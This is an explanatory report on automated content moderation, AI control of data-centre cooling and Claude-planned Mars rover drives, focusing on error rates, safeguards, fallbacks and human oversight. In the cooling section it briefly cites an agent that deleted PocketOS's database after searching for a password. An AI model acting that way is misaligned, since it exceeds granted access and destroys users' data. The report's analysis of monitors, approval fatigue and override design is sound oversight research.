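TikTok adds that 97.6% of the automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". This could mean that staff checked a random sample and agreed with 97.6% of it, or that nobody overturned 97.6% of the decisions, which would be much weaker evidence. The previous report gave a figure of 99.2%, but that was accuracy and the new figure is precision, so the lower number does not necessarily mean that quality declined.

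In the figures Trujillo and colleagues collected, TikTok reports a precision of 97.6%, a recall of 93.8% and an accuracy of 91.8%. The recall equals the share of violating content handled without human review, so TikTok may have calculated it from the violations it found, without counting those it missed.

The accuracy figure supports this reading. Of every 1,000 violating items that TikTok found, automation would have removed 938. At a precision of 97.6%, it would also have removed about 23 harmless ones. That makes 938 correct decisions out of 1,023, or 91.7%, almost exactly the accuracy TikTok reports. If TikTok had also counted the harmless posts it correctly left alone, its accuracy would have been close to 100%, like Facebook's. The 93.8% therefore probably doesn't measure how much violating content stayed online, and comparing it with Facebook's 52% would be a mistake.

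TikTok claims that 99.5% of the videos it removed were taken down before anyone reported them. This figure has the same limitation, because it excludes violations that neither users nor software found.

### Why reinstatements are not an error rate

TikTok reinstated about 6.3 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, equal to 3.3% of the number it removed. In a reply to critics in April, TikTok (2026) cited its restoration of fewer than 5% of removed videos as "data about the accuracy of our moderation".

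But the figure includes a wrongful removal only if someone finds it, usually through an appeal. Many users don't appeal, because they don't care about the video, don't understand the notice or expect to lose. If one in three wrongful removals led to a successful appeal, 6.3 million reinstatements would imply 18.9 million wrongful removals, or 10% of the total. Moderators can also reject a justified appeal or reinstate a video that broke the rules. Some of the videos reinstated in April had been removed in March, so the removal and reinstatement counts cover slightly different sets of videos.

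The fall from 4.8% to 3.3% between the first and second quarters is just as hard to interpret. TikTok may have made fewer mistakes, received fewer appeals or judged them more strictly. The descriptions also differ. IT-Online reports videos reinstated "after further review", which could include mistakes that TikTok corrected without an appeal, while allAfrica reports videos reinstated after successful appeals.

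To estimate its error rate, a platform would need moderators to judge a random sample of removed videos without knowing the original decision. It would also need them to judge a sample of videos it left up, to estimate how many violations it misses.

### Appeals inside and outside the platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets users challenge a platform's decision without going to court, either by complaining to the platform or by taking the dispute to an independent body certified under the act. In the law's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, independent bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram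 and TikTok. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

Both percentages are many times TikTok's 3.3%, but a single platform could produce figures similar to all three. For example, it might remove a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly.

| Stage | Rightly removed | Wrongly removed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All removals | 950,000 | 50,000 | 5% are wrong |
| Appeals to the platform | 60,000 | 30,000 | The platform reverses 27,000, which is 30% of appeals and 2.7% of removals |
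| Disputes before an independent body | 48 | 52 | The body overturns 52% |

People with good grounds are more likely to appeal, so mistakes are much more common among appeals than among all removals. The few users who go on to an independent body have already lost one appeal and still think they are right. A platform that makes far more mistakes could also produce the same outcomes. If only one in ten people with a wrongly removed post appealed, the 30,000 appeals in the table would represent 300,000 wrongful removals, an error rate of 30%, and every percentage in the last two rows would stay the same.

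These appeals still make a lot of work for people. If appeals to TikTok succeed at the average EU rate, its 6.3 million reinstatements in one quarter would have taken about 21 million appeals, four times the number of videos it removed without automation. TikTok said in a California filing that moderators decide appeals, so automation may have moved much of their work from before the removal to after it.

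Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*. About 12,400 were within its remit and complete enough to process. The centre made over 10,200 decisions, but in 72% of them the platform had not handed over the content, so the centre made a default decision in the user's favour without judging the post.

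The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the roughly 2,900 cases where it saw the content. Including default decisions would raise this to 88%, so reports of overturn rates from these bodies need to specify whether they count such decisions. For removed content, the centre overturned 52% of the nearly 600 decisions it could review. The Commission's figure is also 52%, but it covers several bodies and an earlier period.

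Account suspensions were the hardest to review. Users sent the centre over 14,000 requests, and more than 5,000 fell within its remit. It could review fewer than 150, about 1% of all requests. The centre asks platforms for the last post that led to a suspension, but they often replied that they couldn't find it, or sent only the user's profile description. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

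The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed. That may suggest platforms are more careful with accounts than with single posts, but the platforms largely determined which cases the centre could review. If they found evidence more readily for suspensions they could defend, the true share of wrongful suspensions among these disputes would be higher than 35%. A default decision does little to help users whose cases the centre could not review, because its decisions are not binding.

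Even a successful dispute takes time. The centre needed 65 days on average. Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude although it was blurred as Meta's rules require. The photographer brought a dispute in December 2025 and got the photo back in March 2026. Restoring a post or account does not recover the audience the post would have had when it was new, or the income a seller lost while suspended.

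Appeals are even worse at finding violations that platforms miss. A person whose video is removed has a reason to complain, but when a platform leaves up a hateful post, someone else has to find and report it. The centre overturned 63% of over 2,100 decisions to leave content up. About half of these cases came from organisations that look for hate speech, so they show where platforms miss it but not how often. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its reviewed disputes, mostly about hate speech in Slovak. Out of more than 1,000 cases from digiQ and two similar groups, the centre knows of only a handful in which the platforms acted on its decisions.

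### Meta's move to language models

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors, RTÉ reported. Older classifiers often fail on satire and new slang, which language models are supposed to handle better. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online; the company previously covered about 80 languages. In early tests, one system found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

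The change has gone further than the announcement suggested. According to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, language models already handle half of all requests for human review, and Meta plans for them to handle nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives the target as above 90%. These are shares of review tasks, not of reviewers, although contractors will lose work as their contracts end. The newspaper's sources said the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denies this and cites quality as its reason.

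Meta's main evidence is a set of internal tests in which the models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. This is a real improvement, since changing the threshold alone usually improves one measure and worsens the other. But the size of the gain depends on the reviewers' own error rate, which these figures don't include. If reviewers get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, the models get 8.7 wrong. If Meta then makes 50% more decisions because each one is cheaper, total mistakes rise by about 30%.

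An average can also hide worse results in particular languages or on particular subjects, where Meta's employees see problems. Some told the Financial Times that the company was moving too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that Meta lacked good measures of their performance. In November, others told the Guardian that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Summarising the Guardian's report in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) writes that some teams have shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size. Meta replied with its test results and called claims of politically motivated enforcement "baseless".

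The employees have seen mistakes that the averages leave out, but their accounts can't show how common those mistakes are, and some employees may fear for their jobs. Meta chose the tests and published only the results. They could both be right if the models are better at the repetitive cases that make up most of the work but worse at the unusual ones. The people who used to handle those unusual cases have left.

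The results are also specific to particular models. Meta reportedly used Google's Gemini for moderation before telling staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, and test results for one can't be assumed to hold for the other. Meta says it deploys a system only after it has consistently outperformed existing methods, which should mean repeating the tests after each change of model.

Meta trained the models partly on moderators' past decisions in appeals. This makes good use of cases that were reviewed a second time, but a model could also learn the moderators' mistakes, and it would learn little from wrongful removals that nobody contested.

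In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, write that Meta's plans could lead to fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and less exposure of human reviewers to disturbing material, if the plans meet their goals. The board reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions.

Meta has promised that people will still write the policies, evaluate the systems and make "the most complex, high-impact decisions". Its two examples are reports to law enforcement and the final decision on an appeal against a disabled account. Users can also appeal against the removal of a single post, but Meta has not promised that a person will decide those appeals.

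### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA allows a platform to remove a post with no human involvement. Its safeguards apply mostly after the removal, in addition to any duties under the AI Act and data protection law. Article 17 requires the platform to give the affected user a statement of reasons, which must mention any use of automation in the decision. Article 20 requires it to let users complain free of charge and to have qualified staff supervise the decisions on those complaints, which may not be made solely by automated means.

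Article 20 requires supervision, which is a weaker requirement than a fresh human judgement. A moderator who rereads the post and decides the complaint would clearly satisfy it. A company might argue that an employee who confirms one model recommendation after another does too, but that employee would risk the same approval fatigue as programmers who answer permission prompts. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions does not comply with the act.

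Platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated systems are and how often they may err. The largest platforms report twice a year and must break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. Since the second half of 2025 they have used a common template, which the Commission introduced to make the reports comparable, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

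Trujillo and colleagues checked the first reports in this format against the public database of individual decisions and found problems at all eight platforms. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions there as made without automation, although it usually acted on the day the content appeared. TikTok reported 258.7 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, but the database holds only 169.2 million.

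The platforms' error figures are also inconsistent. Pinterest gave only overall figures, not figures for each language. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements, a gap so wide that the two were probably calculated differently. TikTok reported its figures by country instead of language, so readers cannot tell whether its systems work worse in Hungarian, for example, than in the other languages that Hungarian minorities speak abroad.

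Facebook and Instagram reported results for all 24 official languages. Those figures cover the months before Meta's March announcement, but The Decoder reports that language models were already handling some reviews in 2025. If Meta uses the same method, its next reports could show whether precision or recall has fallen in the languages where its employees say the new systems make mistakes.

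## AI control of data centre cooling

Servers in a data centre turn the electricity they use into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry outside. Some operators now let an AI system adjust this equipment all day without anyone approving the changes. Sensors show the effect of many cooling decisions within minutes.

The AI usually controls cooling by choosing set points. A set point is a target value, such as a chilled water temperature of 7 °C. A conventional controller then adjusts valves, pumps and fans to reach it. The best combination of set points depends on the weather, the servers' workload and how the cooling machines affect one another. For instance, running the cooling towers harder uses more electricity in the towers but sends colder water to the chillers, which then use less.

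### From advice to direct control

Google began using machine learning to study its data centres' efficiency in 2014. It was not planning to let the tools take over managing any of the centres, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency*.

Two years later, Google had a system that recommended settings, which staff checked and applied by hand. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, explain that engineers trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity a whole data centre uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A perfectly efficient building would score 1. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out recommendations that would break the plant's operating limits. Lazic, Boutilier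 and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, report that the system recommended settings for the temperature of the water leaving the cooling tower and for the injection of chilled water.

Google's headline figure was a 40% cut in cooling energy, which Evans and Gao describe as "up to 40 percent" in one place and as consistent in another. Their published evidence is a graph of one day at one site, on which PUE falls when the recommendations are switched on and rises again when they are switched off. They report a 15% reduction in all electricity not used for computing. At a site with a PUE of 1.2, that would reduce total electricity use by 2.5%.

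The staff who applied the recommendations learned from them, for example, that spreading the cooling load over more equipment was better. But they told the developers that this work took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could save as much energy without staff having to apply its recommendations. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system, which controls cooling directly in several Google data centres.

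### The five-minute loop

Every five minutes, the 2018 system goes through the same steps:

1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors in the data centre.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system discards combinations that would break a safety limit or in which it has little confidence. From the rest, it picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
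4. It sends these settings from Google's cloud to the data centre.
5. The control system on site checks them against its own limits.
6. If they pass, the local system applies them, and the equipment moves towards its new set points.

The next set of readings shows what happened, and the loop starts again.

A five-minute cycle produces 288 decisions a day. An employee who took three minutes to check each one would spend over 14 hours a day on a single site, and would approve settings based on readings that were already three minutes old. An employee who approved them faster would probably miss bad settings, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who caught few dangerous commands after dozens of prompts.

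VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018) quotes Dan Fuenffinger, who operates one of Google's data centres, as saying that automation allowed "more granular actions at greater frequency, while making fewer mistakes". The more granular and frequent actions follow from the system's design, but Google published no count of mistakes before or after the change.

### Safeguards and the work left to staff

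Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, two of which apply before anything changes. The system estimates its uncertainty about each possible action and drops those it is unsure of. It also checks actions twice, first in the cloud against limits the data centre's operators have written, then on site against the local system's own limits. The local check would catch an unsafe setting even if a software fault in the cloud had let it through.

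While the AI is in control, the system continuously monitors for broken limits, and the cloud and the plant stay in constant communication. If the AI breaks a limit, the plant automatically moves to a neutral state, gradually enough that equipment doesn't jump from one setting to another. The conventional rules that ran the plant before remain as a backup. A human override takes priority over anything the AI does, and operators can return to the conventional rules at any time.

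Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than the equipment could handle, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

Staff no longer approve each action, but they set the limits, watch the plant and decide when to take back control. It can be hard for them to judge whether the AI is working properly when its choices look odd. During a tornado watch in the American Midwest, the AI changed a plant's settings in a way that the operators found counterintuitive, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018). When they looked more closely, they found that the change saved energy in those conditions. Overruling every surprising setting would lose some of the savings, but operators who get used to surprises may be slow to recognise a fault. The fixed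 limits matter because they apply even when operators can't tell a fault from an unusual but efficient setting.

### Google's results

Gamble and Gao report that when the system launched, cooling efficiency was 12% better than before AI control, and nine months later it was around 30% better. They measured the electricity needed per ton of cooling (about 3.5 kW of heat removed). These figures can't be added to the earlier 40% or compared with it directly, because the measure, the sites and the permitted range of settings differed.

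Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to training data, which grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million examples in the same period. But the data grew steadily over time, and Google may have been steadily improving other things at these sites too, which could also explain the gain. The graph also shows a trailing twelve-month average. If its early points included months before direct control, part of the rise would come from those months dropping out of the average, even if the AI never improved.

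Google compared the plants with their own past performance, so changes in weather, equipment or computing load could also have contributed to the savings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) mentions that the 2016 claim has been criticised for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. The 2018 figures have the same weaknesses.

### Live trials at two other sites

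*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment that used a much better comparison. Researchers from DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which supplies building control systems, adapted Google's method to two chiller plants that did not serve data centres. One cooled buildings on a university campus, and the other a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

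At each site, the AI and Trane's conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each changeover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, so that a run of cool days would not skew the results.

Cooling used 9% less energy under the AI than under the conventional controller on the campus, and 13% less at the mixed-use site. The AI kept temperatures and other readings within their limits about as often. Engineers had tuned the conventional controller before the trial, so the savings might be larger at an ordinary plant. But the AI saved most when the weather was cool and demand was low. It had fewer options when the equipment ran near full capacity, so a site in a hot climate might save less.

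Savings grew during at least one trial, as they had at Google. Luo and colleagues suggest more data, corrections to the software, and autumn weather as explanations, but they could not separate these effects because comparing versions of the system would have taken many more weeks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the trials as evidence for AI control of commercial cooling, but notes that they were two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

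The AI chose 12 settings at a time, including the water temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps to run. It had to satisfy 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. Software can guarantee that the settings stay within their limits by never requesting one outside the range, but it has to predict whether the sensor readings will stay within theirs.

To allow for mistakes in the predictions, the researchers used ten neural networks and measured how much their answers differed. For a limit *u*, the system kept an action only if

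μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction and σ is the standard deviation across the networks. Suppose the supply water must not exceed 7.0 °C and the networks predict 6.7 °C on average. If σ is 0.2 °C, the total is 6.9 °C and the action stays on the list. If σ is 0.5 °C, the total is 7.2 °C and the system rejects it, although the average prediction is the same.

The system also experimented on the working plant. In about 5% of decisions, or 14 a day, it chose an action that looked promising but uncertain, to learn from the result. These actions still had to satisfy all the limits.

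### The human work behind automatic control

Luo and colleagues found that writing down the limits took a lot of time. Facility managers can usually recognise an unacceptable situation, but these managers had never had to list every such situation in advance, in mathematical form. Some of their limits contradicted each other and left the AI with no permitted action. Others were too strict, and the researchers discovered several of these by noticing that the conventional controller was doing things the AI was not allowed to do.

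The old controller's records covered less than a year and were poor training data. It had followed fixed rules, so many settings never changed and the records could not show what would happen if they did. At first the networks predicted energy use from the weather and other conditions, and the settings had no effect on their predictions. These predictions fitted the records well but were useless for choosing an action. The researchers used engineers' knowledge to build tests, such as whether the network predicted that running two chillers would waste energy when demand was low. They later trained the networks only on data from days when the AI was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the conventional controller.

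The researchers wrote fixed rules for one of the system's most consequential choices, how many chillers to run, instead of leaving it to the networks. A chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so this choice required planning much further ahead than the other settings did.

### Why a cooling plant can run without approvals

A cooling plant suits this arrangement partly because the AI can choose only from a short list of settings, each with a minimum and a maximum. Unlike the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, it can't search for a password or invent a new kind of action. Sensors also soon show whether a decision worked, and the AI or a person can usually correct a poor set point in the next cycle. The plant still needs firm limits to prevent harm that is harder to reverse, such as wear from switching chillers on and off too often or damage to overheated servers.

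The most important reason is that a conventional controller can take over. Operators can switch the AI off before they know why it failed, and the plant keeps cooling. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the conventional controller took over automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or produced no valid action. Google's engineers and Trane could also switch the AI off if its recommendations worried them. The plant accepted AI settings only after an operator had flipped a switch, and after a manual shutdown of the AI, someone at Trane had to flip it again.

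False alarms waste little energy under this arrangement. If AI control saves 10% of a plant's energy but an oversensitive check turns it off a tenth of the time, the saving falls to 9%. Operators can therefore set strict limits and accept many unnecessary handovers. By contrast, when a permission classifier wrongly blocks a command, programmers have no older program to finish the work.

The fallback is only dependable if people keep it in working order. In Luo and colleagues' trials, the conventional controller ran the plant every other day, so it was tested frequently. After two years under AI control alone, a plant's operators would have no recent evidence that the conventional controller still worked. Someone might have replaced a pump or changed a limit without updating the old rules, and new staff might never have seen those rules in use. Operators could check by regularly switching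 to conventional control, though they would lose some savings.

Neither Gamble and Gao nor Luo and colleagues report how often the safeguards took control of a plant away from the AI, or how many of those handovers were necessary.

### Faulty sensors and unfamiliar conditions

All of these checks depend on sensor readings, and Luo and colleagues found many faulty ones. Some were missing, stuck at one value or physically impossible. Others jumped suddenly or were in different units from the limits set for them. The software filled short gaps with recent readings. It detected many other faults, but people found some only by watching the AI's performance closely or investigating why it had lost control of the plant.

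Sensor readings can also drift from the correct value. At one site, the sensors inside the chillers read about 1 °C higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe. The AI learned to compensate by setting the chillers about 1 °C above the supply limit, so the water in the shared pipe came out at the permitted temperature. This was useful, but if a technician recalibrated the chillers' sensors, the learned correction would be wrong until the AI adapted. The limit on the supply pipe would still be there to catch the error.

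This design would not catch drift in the supply temperature sensor. If the sensor read 1 °C too low, the AI would keep the water too warm, and both layers of verification would miss the error because they rely on the same reading. To detect this, an operator would need a second sensor or an independent sign of trouble, such as rising server temperatures.

In unfamiliar conditions, such as a record heatwave, the networks have to predict the effect of settings at temperatures missing from their training data. If their predictions differ widely, the uncertainty rule removes the risky actions, and if no actions are left, the conventional controller takes over. However, all ten networks were trained on the same records, so they could all make the same wrong prediction. The uncertainty rule would then not block the action, and only a fixed limit, the monitoring or a person could stop it.

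Lazic and colleagues worked on a separate Google system, which controlled the fans and water flow on server floors. They list unexpected events, limited data and expensive failures as common obstacles to using learned control on physical equipment. To address these, they varied the settings at random within safe limits for a few hours, so that the system learned how the server floor responded.

Meta trains its cooling AI in a simulator. The simulator calculates how a building would behave under weather and computing loads that have not occurred there, and the AI can make mistakes without overheating servers. This helps only to the extent that the simulator is accurate under those conditions, which engineers have had the least chance to check.

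### Savings claims in 2026

Companies still cite Google's reported 40% saving in cooling energy. The data centre research company Uptime Institute warns in *AI cooling optimization* (August 2026) that reported savings are often not directly comparable and may give operators little idea of what they could save at their own sites.

Meta's AI has directly set the airflow at one group of data centres since a pilot began in 2021. The company reports that this has cut supply fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and says temperatures stayed within specification. In *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, Benitez describes automated control at Equinix, which rents out data centre space. A gateway rejects any recommendation outside safe limits and sends feedback to the model, which learns not to repeat that recommendation. Equinix claims to have saved 900 MWh a year in Frankfurt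 and improved annual power usage effectiveness (PUE) by 10% at a site in Singapore.

The table applies these claims to a hypothetical data centre that draws 15 MW. Computing uses 10 MW, cooling uses 4 MW (including 1 MW for supply fans), and everything else uses 1 MW.

| Claimed saving | Power saved | Share of the site's electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of cooling energy | 1.6 MW | 10.7% |
| 10% of PUE | 1.5 MW | 10.0% |
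| 10% of cooling energy | 0.4 MW | 2.7% |
| 20% of supply fan energy | 0.2 MW | 1.3% |
| 900 MWh a year | 0.1 MW | 0.7% |

A 10% improvement in PUE saves nearly as much energy here as a 40% cut in cooling energy, and more than seven times as much as a 20% cut in fan energy. Benitez gives no PUE for either site before the change, and Equinix also spent $36 million on more efficient equipment at 79 sites, so readers can't tell how much of any improvement came from AI.

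Published results are also likely to favour successes, because a company whose trial saved nothing has less reason to publish. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that few organisations have experience with AI designed for data centres, and that those with experience are reluctant to share results with competitors.

Suppliers' newest claims are about speed. Phaidra (2026), led by Jim Gao, who co-wrote both of Google's accounts, sells AI control for the liquid cooling of AI chips. When a large training job starts, thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds, but a conventional controller responds only after the coolant warms up. Phaidra claims that its system uses the chips' power draw to respond in under 10 seconds instead of three to five minutes, and reduces temperature overshoot by 75% to 80%. It is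 extending the system across the liquid-cooled data centres of CoreWeave, a cloud company. The performance figures come from joint tests by the companies involved and measure temperature stability, not energy use.

Phaidra says operators now overcool their data centres as a buffer against sudden heat, and could safely run the water warmer if temperatures were steadier. If the claims are right and operators do this, they would lose the buffer. A conventional controller that took over as the fallback during a surge might then be too slow to keep the chips from overheating or slowing down. An operator who raises the water temperature would therefore need to retest the fallback at the new setting.

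Most operators are not ready to give AI this much control. When Donnellan and colleagues asked what they would allow a properly trained AI system to do, 71% would let it analyse sensor data and alarms, but only 31% would let it control equipment by adjusting settings such as cooling set points within fixed ranges, down from 35% in 2025. Just 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment. The question asked what operators would allow rather than what they already do, and it did not specify a type of AI.

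Their caution makes financial sense. Of the operators who had a significant outage in the past three years, 71% said their worst one cost at least $100,000. Equinix reports saving 900 MWh a year in Frankfurt, which would be worth $90,000 at $100 per MWh, so one such outage could cancel a year's savings. NTT Data and the cooling manufacturer Daikin were still at an early stage and planned to start a trial of AI control in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*.

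### Language models as assistants to technicians

The systems that set temperatures and airflow at Google, Meta and Equinix predict numbers from other numbers and choose from a fixed set of actions. They are not chatbots, though data centres have also started to use language models, mainly to help staff understand what the equipment is doing.

Phaidra sells control agents that adjust the cooling and, separately, Prism, a language-model assistant that helps technicians find, rank and investigate faults, as AI Engineer's *AI control systems for data centers* explains. A technician could ask Prism why one row of servers is running warm and get an answer drawn from the equipment's data. Aligned Data Centers announced in September 2026 that it was deploying Prism for its operations staff, according to Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure*.

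A person using this kind of assistant still decides what to do, much as Google's staff did in 2016. But the limits that protect a plant from a bad set point do not stop the assistant from giving a technician a wrong explanation. If it reports a pump fault when a sensor has failed, the technician may shut down working equipment. The amount of data makes such errors plausible. Two Phaidra employees gave a 2026 conference talk titled "Semantic Blindness: 500,000 Sensors Confused an LLM".

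Benitez hopes AI agents will eventually run physical equipment and deal directly with suppliers' agents, but writes that very few companies are doing this yet.

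## Mars rover drives planned by a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove two routes on Mars that Claude had planned. Engineers had to finish all their checks before they sent the commands, because radio signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to stop the rover in the middle of a drive. The operators of a cooling plant, by contrast, can switch its AI off at any moment.

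*NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, calls these the first drives on another world that AI had planned. Perseverance had already been steering itself around rocks for years, using other software. For these drives, a language model, Claude, chose the waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Human planners had chosen them for every earlier drive. The rover also carries a separate scheduling program, On Board Planner, which has adjusted the timing of its activities since October 2023, as Chien, Francis and Gaines explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026).

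### Why checking has to come first

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the distance to Mars as 362 million kilometres, which a radio signal crosses in about 20 minutes. If a wheel began to sink, engineers would find out 20 minutes later at the earliest, and their command to stop would take another 20 minutes to arrive. The second drive covered 246 metres in two and a half hours, and at that pace the rover would travel about 65 metres during the 40-minute delay.

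A driving mistake can strand a rover permanently. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out. Planners therefore work out the whole route in advance, usually with waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. They send it to the rover and see the result afterwards.

### From orbital images to rover commands

JPL engineers gave Claude the planning task through Claude Code, along with data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude analysed images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, and slope data from digital elevation models. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and then laid out a continuous path.

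According to Anthropic, Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers developed for an earlier Mars mission.

This kind of self-criticism can catch a waypoint that is too close to a visible boulder, but it can't reveal anything missing from the images, because the model reviews its draft using those same images. HiRISE images have a resolution of 25 cm at best (Verma, Maimone et al., *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, 2025), so smaller rocks are generally invisible in them.

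### Simulation against a digital copy of the rover

Before sending the commands to the rover, the engineers ran them through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables (the kinds of readings the rover sends home). JPL says this was to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. The mission uses this simulation every day, so Claude's plans went through a check that JPL already used for human plans.

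A simulator can expose a faulty command or a path that tilts the rover too far, without risk to the real machine. But the number of variables doesn't show how closely the simulated ground matches Mars. Even models of the rover can be wrong. When engineers retested the rover's parts for a longer mission, they found that it was using its wheel brakes much more than they had modelled, as Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* (2026).

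Simulators can also run one plan many times under varying conditions. In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) ran one plan 200 times, with randomly varying speeds, for a simulated rover based on NASA's VIPER Moon mission. The rover finished within its 24-hour limit in 99.5% of the runs. That forecast depends on the assumed range of speeds being right. JPL and Anthropic give no comparable figure for the Perseverance drives.

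### What the engineers changed

Engineers then reviewed the plans and made only minor changes, according to Anthropic. In the one change it describes, they divided the route more precisely than Claude had in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. The rover's photographs, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did.

JPL writes that the AI used "the same imagery and data that human planners rely on", but that can't include the photographs from the ground. The reviewers caught the problem using those photographs, so an engineer with only the orbital images might have approved the original route.

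The engineers could also examine this plan in more detail than a typical coding agent's plan because it already contained the exact commands. Approving it therefore meant approving nearly every action in it. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, but two lightly edited rover plans are too few for a comparison.

Nobody has published how often these reviewers catch errors. JPL could measure this by planting a dangerous waypoint in some practice plans, as Anthropic did with permission prompts. The engineers would probably do much better than Anthropic's testers, but experts can misjudge Martian ground too. In autumn 2024, JPL's team expected an easy climb up a hill called Summerland Trail because it was only moderately steep and resembled ground that rovers had crossed before. The soil was much looser than it looked, and many drives ended early, as Maimone and colleagues describe. Planners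 eventually got the rover up by driving it across the slope and backwards to reach firmer ground.

### The rover's own checks during the drive

Once Perseverance receives its commands, its onboard software takes over some of the checking. The AutoNav system photographs the terrain as the rover drives, builds a 3D map of hazards and plots a course between the waypoints, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). It can also avoid "keepout zones" that planners mark in advance, like the limits operators set for a cooling plant.

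If AutoNav finds no safe path, the rover stops. Excessive wheel slip or motor current can also end a drive. Verma and colleagues consider most "no path" stops normal, since the rover has avoided an obstacle that nobody knew about. Stopping is usually safe because a parked rover can wait for new instructions. The main drawback is lost driving time.

JPL reports that Perseverance has used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain for more than 90% of the distance it has driven, but the rover did not always choose its own path over that distance. According to figures from Maimone and colleagues up to 11 December 2025, it drove about 75% of its distance in the mode that steers around hazards. For another 23%, it followed the path sent from Earth without acting on any map it made. Verma and colleagues count driving as autonomous if the software mapped the terrain, even when the rover did not act on the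 map.

AutoNav chose among possible paths during the drive on 10 December. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that planners replay information about these paths after a drive to understand why the rover took one over the others. An annotated image from NASA shows the route Claude planned and the route the rover took as separate lines. AutoNav could have made up for a poorly placed waypoint, so the successful drives are evidence about the whole system of Claude, the simulation, the engineers and AutoNav.

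AutoNav uses only the rover's own view of the ground and can't plan far ahead. In spring 2024, people had to guide the rover manually for two months because the terrain was too steep or rocky for AutoNav's settings. Engineers had limited AutoNav to slopes of 16 degrees, a cautious figure based on how a test rover performed in pure sand. They later raised the limit so the rover could use AutoNav on steeper ground, but this made the rover rely more on its other protections against slipping.

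### Results and expectations

Perseverance completed both routes, driving 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The total of 456 metres is about 1% of the 45.22 km that the rover had driven by 11 October 2026. Both drives were shorter than one in June 2025, when the rover covered 411.7 metres in one Martian day on a route that people had planned.

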